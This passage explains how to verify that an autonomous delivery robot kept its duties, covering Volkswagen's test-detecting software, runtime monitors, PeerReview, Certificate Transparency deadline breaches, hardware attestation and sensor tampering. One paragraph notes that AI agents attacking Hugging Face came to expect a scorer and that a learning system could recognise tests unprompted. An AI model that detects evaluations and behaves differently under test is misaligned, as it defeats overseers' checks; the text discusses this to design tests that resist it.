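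The official emissions test ran the car on a dynamometer (a set of rollers) in a laboratory, through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and switched to a mode that met the limits. On the road, it substantially reduced the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In 2014 the engineers added a feature that used the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests more reliably, presumably because a car on rollers doesn't need steering. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

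Volkswagen also concealed the software from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the statement of facts it accepted as true in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. To sell a new model, a manufacturer had to send the EPA its test results and a description of every device that altered the emission controls, with a reason for each. The agency would not certify a car with a "defeat device", meaning an unjustified device that weakened the controls in normal driving. Volkswagen left the software out of its applications but sent with them a signed statement that all vehicles had been tested "in accordance with good engineering practice". The signature was genuine, and the test results were what the laboratory had measured.

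In the formula, r was close to 1, and repeating the standard test a thousand times would have produced a thousand passes. Measuring emissions on the road exposed the cars. A West Virginia University study, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation and published in March 2014, found large differences between emissions on the road and in the laboratory. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than eighteen months, while its employees offered innocent technical explanations.

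The EPA issued Volkswagen a first notice of violation on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test cars in use with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

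People at Volkswagen had to program the cars to recognise a test. A system that learns its behaviour might recognise one without being programmed to, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face came to expect a scorer.

An insurer should therefore place its test orders from ordinary accounts, at ordinary times and with parcels of ordinary weight, and keep the schedule secret. It can also check without planting orders, by asking a random sample of the operator's customers what they ordered last month and looking for those orders in the books. The robot could not have recognised these orders as tests, because they were selected after it had handled them.

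## When does silence after a deadline prove a breach?

At 14:00 locker 4 is empty, so the robot must send the pharmacy a notice by 14:05. At 14:05 the pharmacy says nothing has arrived. The robot may have failed to send the notice, the network may have lost it, or the pharmacy may have received it and be lying to get a refund. The pharmacy knows whether it received the notice, but an insurer who hears from both sides cannot rule out any of these explanations.

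### From undetermined to kept or broken

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a rule against events while a system is running. It needs the rule in an exact form. In metric temporal logic, a notation for rules with time limits, the duty to notify is

□ (missed → ◇[0,5] notice)

Here □ means "at every moment", → means "if … then", and ◇[0,5] means "at some moment in the next five minutes". The event "missed" occurs at 14:00 if the parcel is not in the locker.

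Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, extend this logic for monitors whose messages may arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. Their monitor returns true, false or unknown, which correspond to kept, broken and undetermined. Suppose the robot numbers its messages and stamps each with the time, and that message 16 arrived at 13:50. The afternoon could then continue in several ways:

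| What the monitor knows | Verdict on the notice |
|---|---|
| 14:00: the locker is empty | Undetermined |
| 14:03: message 17 arrives, a notice stamped 14:02 | Kept |
| 14:07: nothing has arrived since message 16 | Undetermined |
| 14:07: message 17 arrives, a battery report stamped 14:06 | Broken |
| 14:07: message 18 arrives, but message 17 has not | Undetermined |

The battery report proves the breach because its number shows that the robot sent nothing between message 16 and 14:06. Silence alone would not prove it, since the missing message could still arrive with a timestamp of 14:04.

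The monitor tracks gaps, which are periods in which events may still be missing. It starts with one gap that covers all of time. Each message splits a gap at the message's timestamp, and the monitor deletes a gap once it determines that no further events lie inside it. Basin and colleagues designed the logic so that filling a gap never reverses a verdict of true or false. The monitor can reach a verdict before every gap closes, because "unknown or true" evaluates to true and "unknown and false" evaluates to false. One notice sent in time is therefore enough to show that a duty was met, whatever else is missing, and one proven breach refutes the claim that the robot sent every notice that day.

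A monitor can treat disagreement between logs in the same way. If the robot's log contains a notice at 14:03 and the pharmacy's does not, the monitor can mark the notice as unknown until another record settles the question. Always preferring one log would decide the dispute in advance.

Basin and colleagues prove that their monitor eventually reports violations and fulfilments if nothing fails and every message arrives after a finite delay, but they give no such guarantee when messages disappear. They also warn that a verdict may hold only for the timestamps the monitor received, because clocks are not perfectly accurate.

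Without the five-minute limit, the duty would be "missed → ◇ notice", where ◇ means "eventually". No finite record could refute it, just as none could refute a promise to deliver with no deadline. A monitor may call a rule broken only if every possible continuation of the record breaks it, and here a notice could still come later. A rule that begins with □ ("always") has the opposite problem, because no finite record can confirm that it holds for all future orders. The pharmacy should therefore ask for a verdict on each order.

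### Wrong messages and missing messages

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives an example of what a machine's messages can prove. A server has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 8 units to one client and, before getting them back, grants 5 to another. Each client sees a proper reply, but if the clients compare the two signed grants, they can prove to anyone that the server broke its rules by lending 13 units.

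Suppose a server ignores a request. The client can show a third party only its own request, and the server can answer later and blame the network for the delay. The server has committed an *omission fault*, which means it didn't send something a correct machine would have sent. Sending something a correct machine would not send is a *commission fault*.

If the robot signed "P-308 in locker 4 at 13:52" for the pharmacy and "P-308 never left the robot" for the insurer, that would be a commission fault. A missing notice is an omission fault, which the pharmacy can increasingly suspect but not prove.

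### How PeerReview handles a machine that does not answer

PeerReview is a system in which computers run by different organisations check each other. With robots and lockers, it would work like this:

1. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. It attaches a signed value to every message, which serves as a checkpoint of the log. The recipient logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a signed value of its own, so each side can prove that the other logged the exchange.
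2. Every machine has a few witnesses, other machines that check it. Recipients forward the robot's signed values to the robot's witnesses, who ask for the log entries in between. If no single log fits all the values, the robot has tampered with its log or kept more than one.
3. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the robot's software and compare its outputs with those in the log. Any difference proves a fault.
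4. If the robot does not acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the other party sends its witnesses a challenge. The challenge must contain enough evidence to show that a correct machine could answer it. The witnesses pass it on and mark the robot as *suspected* until it responds.
5. The other machines collect challenges and proofs from the witnesses, so that they eventually reach the same view of the robot.

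A machine is *exposed* when somebody holds proof against it, and exposure is permanent. Suspicion ends when the machine answers. Until then, correct machines can refuse to deal with it, which puts pressure on it to answer without anyone having to prove a breach.

The same procedure protects the robot if the pharmacy denies receiving its notice. The robot gives the notice to the pharmacy's witnesses, who forward it, and the pharmacy must acknowledge it or be suspected itself. If the witnesses also record when they received the notice, the robot can show that it tried to give notice before 14:05. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, presented fault detection as a way to settle such "he-said-she-said" disputes.

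In two experiments, PeerReview treated lies and silence differently. In an email system, three faulty computers replied that a stored object did not exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. In a video network with 100 clients, one client refused to pass on any content, and the others stopped sending it content. When the client forwarded content only after a challenge, it still received most of the video in time, but it had to send more data than if it had cooperated. A robot that answers only when challenged could similarly avoid exposure while making every notice late, unless somebody also checks the deadlines.

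The guarantees hold only if messages between correct machines eventually arrive when sent often enough, and if every dishonest machine has at least one honest witness. Witnesses also have access only to messages. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, a false report that nobody can detect without another station or a satellite image. A robot that falsely reports that a road is open or a parcel is cold presents the same difficulty.

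Finally, the software must always produce the same output for the same input. Programs driven by language models often don't, so a witness would also need a record of their random choices. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of autonomous agents, includes fields for the random seed and a hash of the model for this purpose.

### What the checking costs

Haeberlen and colleagues measured the costs on a file server and the email system, using hardware from around 2007.

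| Cost | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty request | 0.078 milliseconds | 1.624 milliseconds |
| Requests a file server can handle, two witnesses each | Full capacity | About a third |
| Traffic per email computer, five witnesses each | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |
| Growth of each email computer's log | n/a | 14.4 MB per hour |

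Nearly all the extra delay came from computing and checking signatures. That delay would matter little to a robot that has five minutes to send a notice. Each server's capacity fell to a third because it also had to check two others by repeating their work, but it could almost reach full capacity in short bursts by postponing those checks.

The larger problem is the number of machines. To be certain of catching every detectable fault when up to 10% of machines may be faulty, each machine needs as many witnesses as there could be faulty machines. The traffic then grows with the square of the system's size, and Haeberlen and colleagues estimated a limit of about 130 email computers on home connections of the time. Accepting a small chance P that some machine has only faulty witnesses reduces the number of witnesses per machine to

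ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

rounded up, where N is the number of machines and φ the share that may be faulty. With 1,000 machines, φ = 10% and P = one in a million, this gives 9 witnesses instead of 100. If the machines also forward only a random selection of signed values, the email system could grow to more than 10,000 computers. *TNIC* (2025) proposes trusted network hardware as another way to reduce PeerReview's traffic.

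### Which faults machines can detect

In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov ask what any such system could achieve. In their example, machines F and H each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D sends the sum to K. If K receives 23, at least one of the three is faulty, but K can't tell which. If D reports 12 when the sum is 13, and F and H help cover this up, K sees nothing unusual.

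They sort all faults into four classes, according to what the correct machines can work out by pooling their evidence about a group of suspects:

| Class | What the evidence shows | Can a system detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Everything is consistent with no fault | No |
| Ambiguous | Some machine is faulty, but perhaps none of the suspects | No |
| Omission | A suspect is faulty, but only if a missing message really was never sent or received | Yes, as a suspicion that can be withdrawn |
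| Commission | The existing messages prove that a suspect is faulty | Yes, with proof |

The proof for non-observable faults works like Zhao's argument about logs, because the observers would see exactly the same messages in a history where every machine is correct.

Omissions are detectable, but they cost more. Let f be the largest number of machines that may be faulty and N the total number, with f + 2 less than N. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov calculate how many messages the correct machines must send, in the worst case, for each message in the original system:

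| Task | Messages needed | With N = 10 and f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect commission faults | f + 2 | 8 |
| Detect omission faults | 3f + 4 | 22 |
| Detect omission faults and agree on the culprits | (N − 1)² | 81 |

The last formula is a minimum only if more than about half the machines may be faulty. For commission faults, agreement requires no extra messages, because a proof convinces any machine that receives it. Omissions have no self-contained proof, so when a late message clears a suspected machine, the machines must update each other. In the worst case, this happens after every message.

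These results apply when nobody knows how long a message can take. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if transmission and processing times have known limits, the correct machines can establish an omission after a finite wait. A verifier therefore has to justify such limits before inferring a breach from silence.

### How long the pharmacy should wait

Suppose the contract requires the robot to *send* its notice by the deadline D and to try k times, with an interval r between attempts, until the pharmacy acknowledges it. Let ε be the largest possible difference between their clocks and δ the longest network delay. The last attempt should then arrive by

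T = D + ε + (k − 1)r + δ

With D = 14:05:00, a clock error of 5 seconds, three attempts 30 seconds apart and a delay of at most 20 seconds, T is 14:06:25. The pharmacy could apply these rules:

- If a notice arrives by 14:05:00, the duty is kept.
- If one arrives between 14:05:00 and 14:06:25, the pharmacy has to rely on the time the robot stamped on it. A dishonest operator could use this window to backdate a notice, though only by up to 85 seconds.
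- If nothing has arrived by 14:06:25, either the robot sent nothing, or the network lost all three attempts, or one of the assumed limits was wrong.

The contract could instead require the notice to *arrive* by 14:05:00. The pharmacy would then need no allowance, and the robot would have to start by 14:03:35 to leave time for three attempts. This wording makes the operator responsible for lost messages. It does not help an insurer who suspects the pharmacy of hiding a notice, so the contract should require delivery to a mailbox run by somebody else.

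Retries seem to make loss negligible. If the network loses 1% of messages and each loss is independent of the others, the chance of losing all three is

0.01³ = 0.000001

or one in a million. Suppose also that the robot fails to send one in every thousand notices it owes. Silence at 14:06:25 would then be about a thousand times more likely to come from the robot than from the network.

But messages sent a minute apart over the same radio link often fail together. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an outage covers all three attempts, the chance of losing them all is

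0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

That is a thousand times higher than the first estimate. Silence is now about equally likely to come from the robot and from the network, so the pharmacy should return "undetermined". A network failure could be even more likely than this estimate, because a robot stuck in a basement is more likely both to owe a notice and to have no signal. A fourth attempt over the same link would barely change this. A second network would help, as would a record from the network operator showing whether the link was working.

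### Regular reports that nothing has happened

If the robot sends a notice only when something goes wrong, the pharmacy can't tell whether silence means that nothing went wrong or that a notice is missing. A *heartbeat* is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A *signed null report* states that nothing of a certain kind happened during a certain period, for example "report 65, 14:00 to 14:01, no failed deliveries".

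If reports 60 to 70 all arrive and none mentions the empty locker, the link was evidently working and the robot did not give notice. The robot has also signed a statement that the locker's record contradicts, which turns the omission into a commission fault that the pharmacy can prove to an insurer. Null reports also let a monitor fill gaps in its knowledge, as the numbered battery report did earlier.

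If the reports stop at 13:58, the pharmacy learns within a minute or two that something is wrong, and it can call someone or send another robot before 14:05. It still cannot tell whether there was an outage or someone switched the robot off. An operator could exploit this by cutting the connection whenever a delivery fails. A contract can discourage that by making reporting a separate duty and limiting how many reports may be missing in a month.

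A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If a separate program determines whether the delivery has failed, it can crash while the heartbeat continues. A null report is a self-reported receipt, and the software may produce it automatically without checking anything.

### A signed promise to publish

Web browsers have relied for years on machines that sign promises with a deadline. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, so an impostor with a wrongly issued certificate could pose as the site. Certificate Transparency is a system of public append-only logs that site owners can search for certificates they did not request.

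When a log receives a certificate, it can immediately return a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period. This period, the maximum merge delay, is usually 24 hours. The certificate normally includes these promises. According to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Chrome and Apple require promises from at least two logs, so the failure of one log does not disable a website.

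The log also regularly signs its current size and root hash, in a statement called a signed tree head. Anybody can use these statements to check the deadline. Entries are numbered from zero, so a tree head of size n covers entries 0 to n − 1. Suppose that entry i has timestamp t, and that the log signed a tree head of size n at time u. The log missed its deadline if

i ≥ n and u > t + 24 hours

In *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* (Ayer, 2024), Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, applied this test to a log run by the company Sectigo. The log timestamped entry 68,595,972 at 11:51:50 on 20 October. It timestamped a tree head of exactly that size, which therefore did not yet include the entry, at 15:48:44 the next day. These two statements from the log proved a delay of almost 28 hours.

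This avoids the usual difficulty with omissions because the log keeps signing statements about its contents, and a missing entry contradicts a signed promise. If the log stopped signing tree heads, its observers would face silence again, so browsers also require logs to stay available. Writing for Chrome, Sleevi (2016) explains in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that downtime can hide mistakes. Earlier that year, Sleevi (2016) reported in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that Chrome would stop treating the Certly log as qualified because it was available less than 99% of the time.

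Joyce (2018) pointed out in *Maximum Merge Delay* that RFC 6962, the internet standard for these logs, contained several inconsistent statements about what logs promised to do before the deadline.

### What followed when logs broke the promise

Google's own log Aviator missed the deadline in October 2016. According to *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016), a few clients submitted so many certificates that the delay rose from its usual 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours, and the protection against flooding did not start when expected. Nobody disputed the breach, but people disagreed about the penalty. Some log operators wanted tolerance for a first mistake, while others feared that Google would appear to favour itself. One participant argued that a flooded log must break some rule because it can only fall behind or reject submissions. Sleevi replied that the rules allowed some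 downtime.

Sleevi decided that one late batch did not justify disqualification. The certificates had all appeared about two hours late, so none had stayed hidden for long. The Google team still agreed to close Aviator to new certificates to answer the charge of favouritism. *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown* (Sleevi, 2016) announced that the log would issue no new promises from 1 December, although the old ones would still count.

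Sectigo's log had further trouble in 2025. In *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*, DeBlasio (2025) reported that Chrome had collected several hundred certificates that the log had failed to include in time. Sectigo blocked new submissions and cleared the backlog within two days, but the log missed the deadline again in late March. The company blamed a slow database and later said it would rather restrict submissions than risk another breach.

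In July 2025, two logs run by TrustAsia missed their merge deadlines at the same time. Ayer (2025), in *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations*, cited entries that had been waiting for about 44 hours in one log and 32 in the other. A surge of submissions and downloads had overloaded both databases. This shared outage would have put both promises at risk for any certificate that had promises from only these two logs.

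TrustAsia's own alarms had not gone off because the program that adds entries was still running and the figures for the delay had stopped updating under the load. The company suspended submissions 15 minutes after Ayer's email arrived. It later added an alarm for the size of the backlog and a rule that stops submissions automatically when the backlog gets too large. Outside monitoring matters here because an overloaded system can still send a normal heartbeat. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time checks by the browser's own team, which aims to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

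### Can anyone prove a breach without holding the promise?

An operator may claim that it never made the promise. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, May 2026) describes a log whose entries had timestamps that implied a missed deadline. The operator replied that it had never returned signed promises for those entries. Chrome's policy counts a delay as a breach only if the log issued a signed promise.

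Ayer argued that the tree head was proof enough. Under the standard, each timestamped entry corresponds to a promise, so a log operator who signs a tree containing the entry also asserts that the promise exists. Chrome accepts certificates from some authorities only if the promise dates from before a cutoff. If the tree head were not enough, an operator could help an untrustworthy authority by backdating promises. Monitors can spot a backdated entry in the log, but they would probably never obtain the signed promise, because the operator could give ordinary submitters a different one.

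Philippe Boneff agreed that a tree head shows that the log could issue promises for the entries it covers, but doubted that the same reasoning applied to their timestamps. This log was a newer type that publishes an entry before it returns a promise. The timestamps suggested that a request had waited too long inside the system, which is different from a submitter holding a promise the log had broken. Ayer did not think this short delay was a reason to reject the log.

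### Publishing first and signing afterwards

These newer logs largely remove the merge delay, the wait between promise and publication. Aas (2025) describes the change at Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Its older logs returned a promise at once and added the certificate later. The newer ones add the certificate, in a batch with others, before returning a signed timestamp that includes the certificate's position in the log. Submitters therefore wait slightly longer for a response.

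Chrome still allows these logs a delay of up to one minute, though it had earlier planned a limit of 10 seconds. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, gives two reasons for not setting the limit to zero. A log could assign an entry a position and publish it slightly later, and even a published entry takes time to reach every reader through caches and networks.

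An overloaded log of this type returns nothing, so the submitter knows it has no receipt and can try another log. The robot's notices could work the same way. If a separate mailbox signs each notice only after publishing it, the robot can keep trying until it has the mailbox's signature, then show that signature if the pharmacy denies receiving anything. The delivery itself can't work this way, because the pharmacy needs the robot's promise at 13:00, an hour before the parcel reaches the locker.

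## What can secure hardware and sensors prove about a physical device?

A mailbox run by somebody else can prove that the robot sent a notice, but the robot's software still controls what the notice contains and whether it is sent. Hardware can provide a check on that software. A small protected part of a chip can report which program the robot holds, show that a particular routine ran, or send a report even when an attacker controls the rest of the software. But anything it reports about the parcel's temperature depends on a sensor that somebody can move.

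### A challenge, a measurement and a signed answer

Remote attestation lets a verifier check which software a distant device holds. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2023), in *ACFA*, describe it in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a value it has not used before.
2. The device measures its memory, which means that it computes a check value over the stored program and the challenge with a secret key.
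3. The device returns the result.
4. The verifier compares it with the result that the expected program would give.

The challenge prevents the device from replaying an old answer. Ordinary software must not have access to the key, because malware with the key could compute the right answer for a program the device no longer holds. Low-cost devices therefore need extra hardware to guard the key and protect the measurement. This hardware and the code that does the measuring form the *root of trust*.

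Some devices sign the answer. The small ones described below instead use a message authentication code, computed with a key that the verifier also holds. If the pharmacy holds the robot's key, the pharmacy could have computed the answer itself, so the answer can convince the pharmacy but not an insurer who disputes it.

A correct answer shows which code was in memory at the time of the measurement, but not that the device ran that code. If the pharmacy sends its challenge at 14:10, the operator could have run an altered program at 13:25, dropped the 11 °C reading, and restored the original program at 14:05. A correct answer also does not show that the expected program was not designed to deceive. Volkswagen installed its test-detecting software on purpose, so attestation would have confirmed it as genuine.

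### Proving that a routine ran

*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes how a device can prove that it ran a program, not just that it holds one. The design, published in 2020 as APEX, is for microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers that run sensors and motors.

Suppose the pharmacy wants a temperature reading. It sends a challenge and specifies which part of memory holds the reading routine and where the output should go. A hardware module monitors the processor's signals and controls a single bit, EXEC, which no software can write. EXEC becomes 1 when the processor starts the routine at its first instruction. It returns to 0 if

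- the processor enters the routine in the middle or leaves it before the last instruction;
- an interrupt breaks in, or another component accesses memory directly during the run;
- anything changes the code, or anything except the routine changes the output;
- anything changes the challenge or the specified memory regions;
- the chip resets.

The chip then computes

proof = MAC(k, code ‖ output ‖ settings ‖ EXEC)

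where the settings are the challenge and the memory regions, and k comes from the device's secret key and the challenge. The pharmacy repeats the calculation with the code it expects and EXEC = 1. If the results match, that code ran from start to finish after the pharmacy issued the challenge, and it produced this output.

Without the rule about changing the challenge, malware could run the routine at noon, when the box was cold, leave EXEC at 1, and answer a 14:00 challenge with the noon reading.

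The proof that a routine ran holds even if an attacker controls all the ordinary software on the device. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues checked the hardware design against 20 formal rules, which took a desktop computer about three minutes. They exclude physical attacks on the chip and do not check the routine for errors, so a buggy routine still gets a valid proof.

The prototype added 302 logic blocks and 44 registers to a small microcontroller, increases of about 16% and 6%. The routine runs at normal speed, but computing the proof takes about 0.9 seconds if the code and output fill 8 KB of program memory on an 8 MHz chip.

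As a demonstration, they built a fire sensor and described such devices as sensors and actuators that "cannot lie". One routine reads the temperature and humidity, and another sounds a buzzer for two seconds by writing a 1 to the memory address wired to it. The proof covers that instruction, but it would be just as valid if someone had unplugged the buzzer and it made no sound.

The ban on interrupts is awkward for a robot, whose software may need to react to an obstacle at any moment. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents PEARTS, which allows proofs of execution alongside an unmodified real-time operating system (one that runs tasks to strict deadlines). PEARTS uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some existing ARM microcontrollers that separates a small secure part of the software from the rest. According to *SMARM+* (2026), an estimated 22 billion devices contain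 chips from the same family, but not all of those chips have TrustZone-M.

Security code can also distort the evidence of whether a deadline was met. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) points out that many trusted services switch off ordinary interrupts while they run. The operating system then misses some of the ticks it counts to keep time, and its clock falls behind. A robot with a slow clock could stamp 13:59 on a delivery made at 14:01, so the pharmacy should prefer the locker's time.

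### Making a compromised device report

Attestation and proofs of execution are passive, meaning they cannot force a device to respond. Malware that cannot forge a response can still withhold it, so the verifier receives nothing.

*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) describes hardware that runs a trusted routine whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a sensor signal, an expired timer or an incoming message. If other software tries to change the routine, alter the event's settings, switch off interrupts or disturb the routine while it runs, the chip resets. After every reset the trusted routine runs first, with interrupts and direct memory access disabled, so malware can force a restart but cannot keep the routine from running.

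The robot could use this for its duty to notify. At 14:00 a timer would start a trusted routine that sends the notice unless the robot holds a receipt signed by the locker. Malware in the navigation software could not stop the attempt. The timer would need a clock that keeps running through resets, since malware could otherwise restart the countdown repeatedly.

ACFA, the design by Caulfield and colleagues, also deals with hijacked programs. An attacker who exploits a bug can make a processor execute genuine instructions in the wrong order, and attestation will still pass because the instructions themselves are unchanged. ACFA's hardware logs each jump from one part of the program to another, in memory that no software can write to. Trusted code sends the log to the verifier whenever a timer expires, the log fills up, the program ends, or the chip restarts.

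The device then pauses and can keep resending the report until an authenticated reply arrives. The reply either allows the program to continue or orders a remedy, such as a shutdown or a software update. In a demonstration, the team exploited a bug they had planted in a password program. The verifier found an impossible jump in the second report and shut the device down. A full round of report and reply took 656 to 768 milliseconds, depending on the program's size.

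ACFA needs custom hardware. *TRACES* (2024) describes similar auditing on existing chips with TrustZone. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) addresses the waiting time instead. Its design, CARAMEL, divides the log in half. The program continues and fills the second half while a protected communication link sends the first. If both halves fill up before a reply arrives, the device pauses as in ACFA.

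The last two runtime overheads in the table come from timing four programs, including a medical syringe pump and the motor control of a small rover, with a round-trip network delay of 100 milliseconds. Each overhead is relative to a design that sends the same log without ensuring that it arrives.

| Design | What it provides | Logic blocks added | Registers added | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
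| APEX | Proof that a routine ran | 302 | 44 | About 0.9 seconds to prove 8 KB |
| GAROTA | A routine that malware cannot block | 42 | 33 | None measurable |
| ACFA | Reports of every jump, with a pause after each | 275 | 202 | Programs take 48.9–70.9% longer |
| CARAMEL | The same reports, usually with a shorter pause | 541 | 283 | 24.8–41.3% longer, or 15.5–22.6% with twice the log memory |

CARAMEL is faster, but it can let a hijacked program keep running after a report, a risk these figures don't show. ACFA pauses the program at each report until the verifier approves it, whereas CARAMEL lets the program continue until the reply arrives or the second half of the log is full. The pharmacy will still get the evidence, but the robot may have dropped the parcel by then.

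### When somebody cuts the radio or the power

These designs prevent malware from suppressing a report inside the device. They cannot carry the report across a dead network. With ACFA in its strict form, the result depends on what somebody interferes with:

| Interference | What the device does | What the pharmacy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Malware tries to block the report | Trusted code sends it anyway | The report |
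| Somebody jams the radio | It stays paused and resends the report | Nothing until the link returns, then the report |
| Somebody cuts the power | Nothing | Nothing until the device restarts, then a new report |
| Somebody opens the device and alters the chip | Outside the guarantee | Possibly a false report with a valid check value |

These chips keep the log in working memory, so a power cut erases the evidence of any jumps recorded since the last report.

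With strict ACFA, the pause at least penalizes suppression, because an operator who cuts the link after a failed delivery also stops the processor from doing further work until the verifier replies.

But stopping a machine can break an obligation. If the paused chip also controls the cooling, the parcel will warm up while the robot waits for a reply. Caulfield and colleagues therefore describe a looser version in which the chip resumes after a time limit, which weakens the guarantee. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents a third option, PAIR, which disables only the task that broke the rules and lets the others continue. The cooling would then keep running after an attack on the navigation software, but PAIR does not by itself ensure that a report reaches anyone.

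The last row of the table, physical attacks, is the most serious for the pharmacy because the robot's operator has the robot in its workshop every night. GAROTA, APEX, ACFA and CARAMEL all exclude such attacks, which is reasonable when a device's owner fears malware from the internet. A manufacturer can make the chip hard to open, but the pharmacy then relies on that protection and on the manufacturer's handling of the keys, which the formal proofs don't cover.

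### A correct program and a false temperature

If nobody tampers with the chip, a proof of execution can show that the right routine on this particular device read the right port at 13:25, and that nobody changed the value afterwards. The value still may not match the medicine's actual condition.

Somebody could put an ice pack against the sensor, or take the sensor out of the box and leave it in a refrigerator. In GAROTA's temperature alarm, the sensor is a thermistor, a component whose resistance changes with temperature, and the alarm goes off when the voltage passes a threshold. Somebody could also replace the thermistor with an ordinary resistor of the right value, so that the voltage would never reach the threshold and the trusted routine, though intact, would never run.

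Formal proofs have the same limit. *Cerisier* (2026) includes a proof about a trusted sensor readout, in which one protected program reads the sensor and another processes the result. The model represents setting up the sensor by writing the number 21 to a memory address. The proof can therefore show that nobody tampered with the 21 on its way to the verifier, but not that the room was at 21 degrees, because the model doesn't include the room's temperature.

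Engineers have moved the protection closer to the sensor. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) describes earlier systems that sign each measurement or include the sensor's configuration in the attestation. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) proposes sensors that reveal tampering, because a compromised sensor could otherwise produce false values that pass cryptographic checks. It suggests deriving each sensor's key from tiny physical differences between chips, which are hard to copy. This would make it difficult to swap the sensor for another, but it would not detect someone cooling the original sensor with an ice pack.

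Sensors can also fail without tampering. *ChainGuards* (2026) lists drift, bias, missing data and readings stuck at one value among the common faults. Several sensors can compensate for one bad one, and *From bits to atoms* (2026) recommends combining different types, provided enough of them are trustworthy. Three thermometers that the operator chose and installed protect the pharmacy if one breaks, but they offer little protection if the operator is dishonest.

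### What readings ten minutes apart can show

Even a perfect sensor in the right place can miss a warm spell between readings. If the robot records 6 °C at 13:30 and again at 13:40, the box could have been above 8 °C from 13:32 to 13:38. If a six-minute rise starts at a random moment, readings every ten minutes have a 40% chance of missing it.

The pharmacy can narrow the claim to what the readings support. They support "every reading was below 8 °C" and, if no reading is missing, "the sensor was never above 8 °C for ten minutes without a break". They don't support the tolerance suggested earlier, at most ten minutes above 8 °C in total, because they could miss two separate six-minute rises, which together would exceed it.

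The readings can support a stronger claim if somebody knows how fast the temperature can change. Let two readings T₁ and T₂ be Δ minutes apart, and suppose that the temperature cannot rise or fall by more than R degrees a minute. The highest temperature in between occurs if the box warms as fast as possible and then cools as fast as possible:

highest possible temperature = (T₁ + T₂ + RΔ) / 2

| Fastest change | Time between readings | Highest possible temperature between two readings of 6 °C |
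|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C per minute | 10 minutes | 7.5 °C |
| 1 °C per minute | 10 minutes | 11 °C |
| 1 °C per minute | 3 minutes | 7.5 °C |

In the first case, readings every ten minutes are enough to prove that the sensor stayed below 8 °C, but in the second the robot would have to measure more often. The limit R has to come from tests of the box, and it probably won't hold if somebody opens the lid, so the pharmacy would also want a record of when the lid was opened.

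Another way to avoid the problem is to use a circuit like GAROTA's, which continuously compares the voltage with the threshold and triggers the routine when the voltage crosses it. A short rise between two readings would then still leave a trace. The circuit is still vulnerable to a swapped or badly placed sensor.

### The tachograph, a sealed witness in the lorry

European lorries have long carried tachographs, which record driving times and speeds so that inspectors can find drivers who drove too fast or too long without a break. In the digital version, a motion sensor on the gearbox sends signals to a recording unit. The haulage company has physical access to both parts and could be fined for what they record, so it has the opportunity and a motive to tamper with them.

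European security requirements for the device assume that users will attack almost every part of it. They might unscrew the sensor from the gearbox, disturb it with heat or electromagnetic fields, or interfere with its power supply. They might also modify the hardware or software, replay or delete motion data, or change stored records. Encryption helps against some of these attacks, but not against unscrewing the sensor, because a detached sensor can correctly report that it detects no movement while the lorry is on the motorway.

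The second-generation device, or smart tachograph, adds evidence that does not depend on the gearbox. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires a satellite receiver that works with Galileo, Europe's navigation system, and can support authentication. Trans.INFO's *Stoneridge launches updated smart 2 tachograph with OSNMA security feature* describes a later model that verifies that its signals come from Galileo, which makes it harder to feed the receiver a false position.

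A smart tachograph checks whether the speed from satellite data agrees with the speed from the vehicle's motion sensor. *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* describes road tests of this comparison. The method coped with tunnels, missing data, delays between the two signals, and simple manipulations such as multiplying a speed by a constant. To avoid detection, a cheat has to falsify both signals so that they agree.

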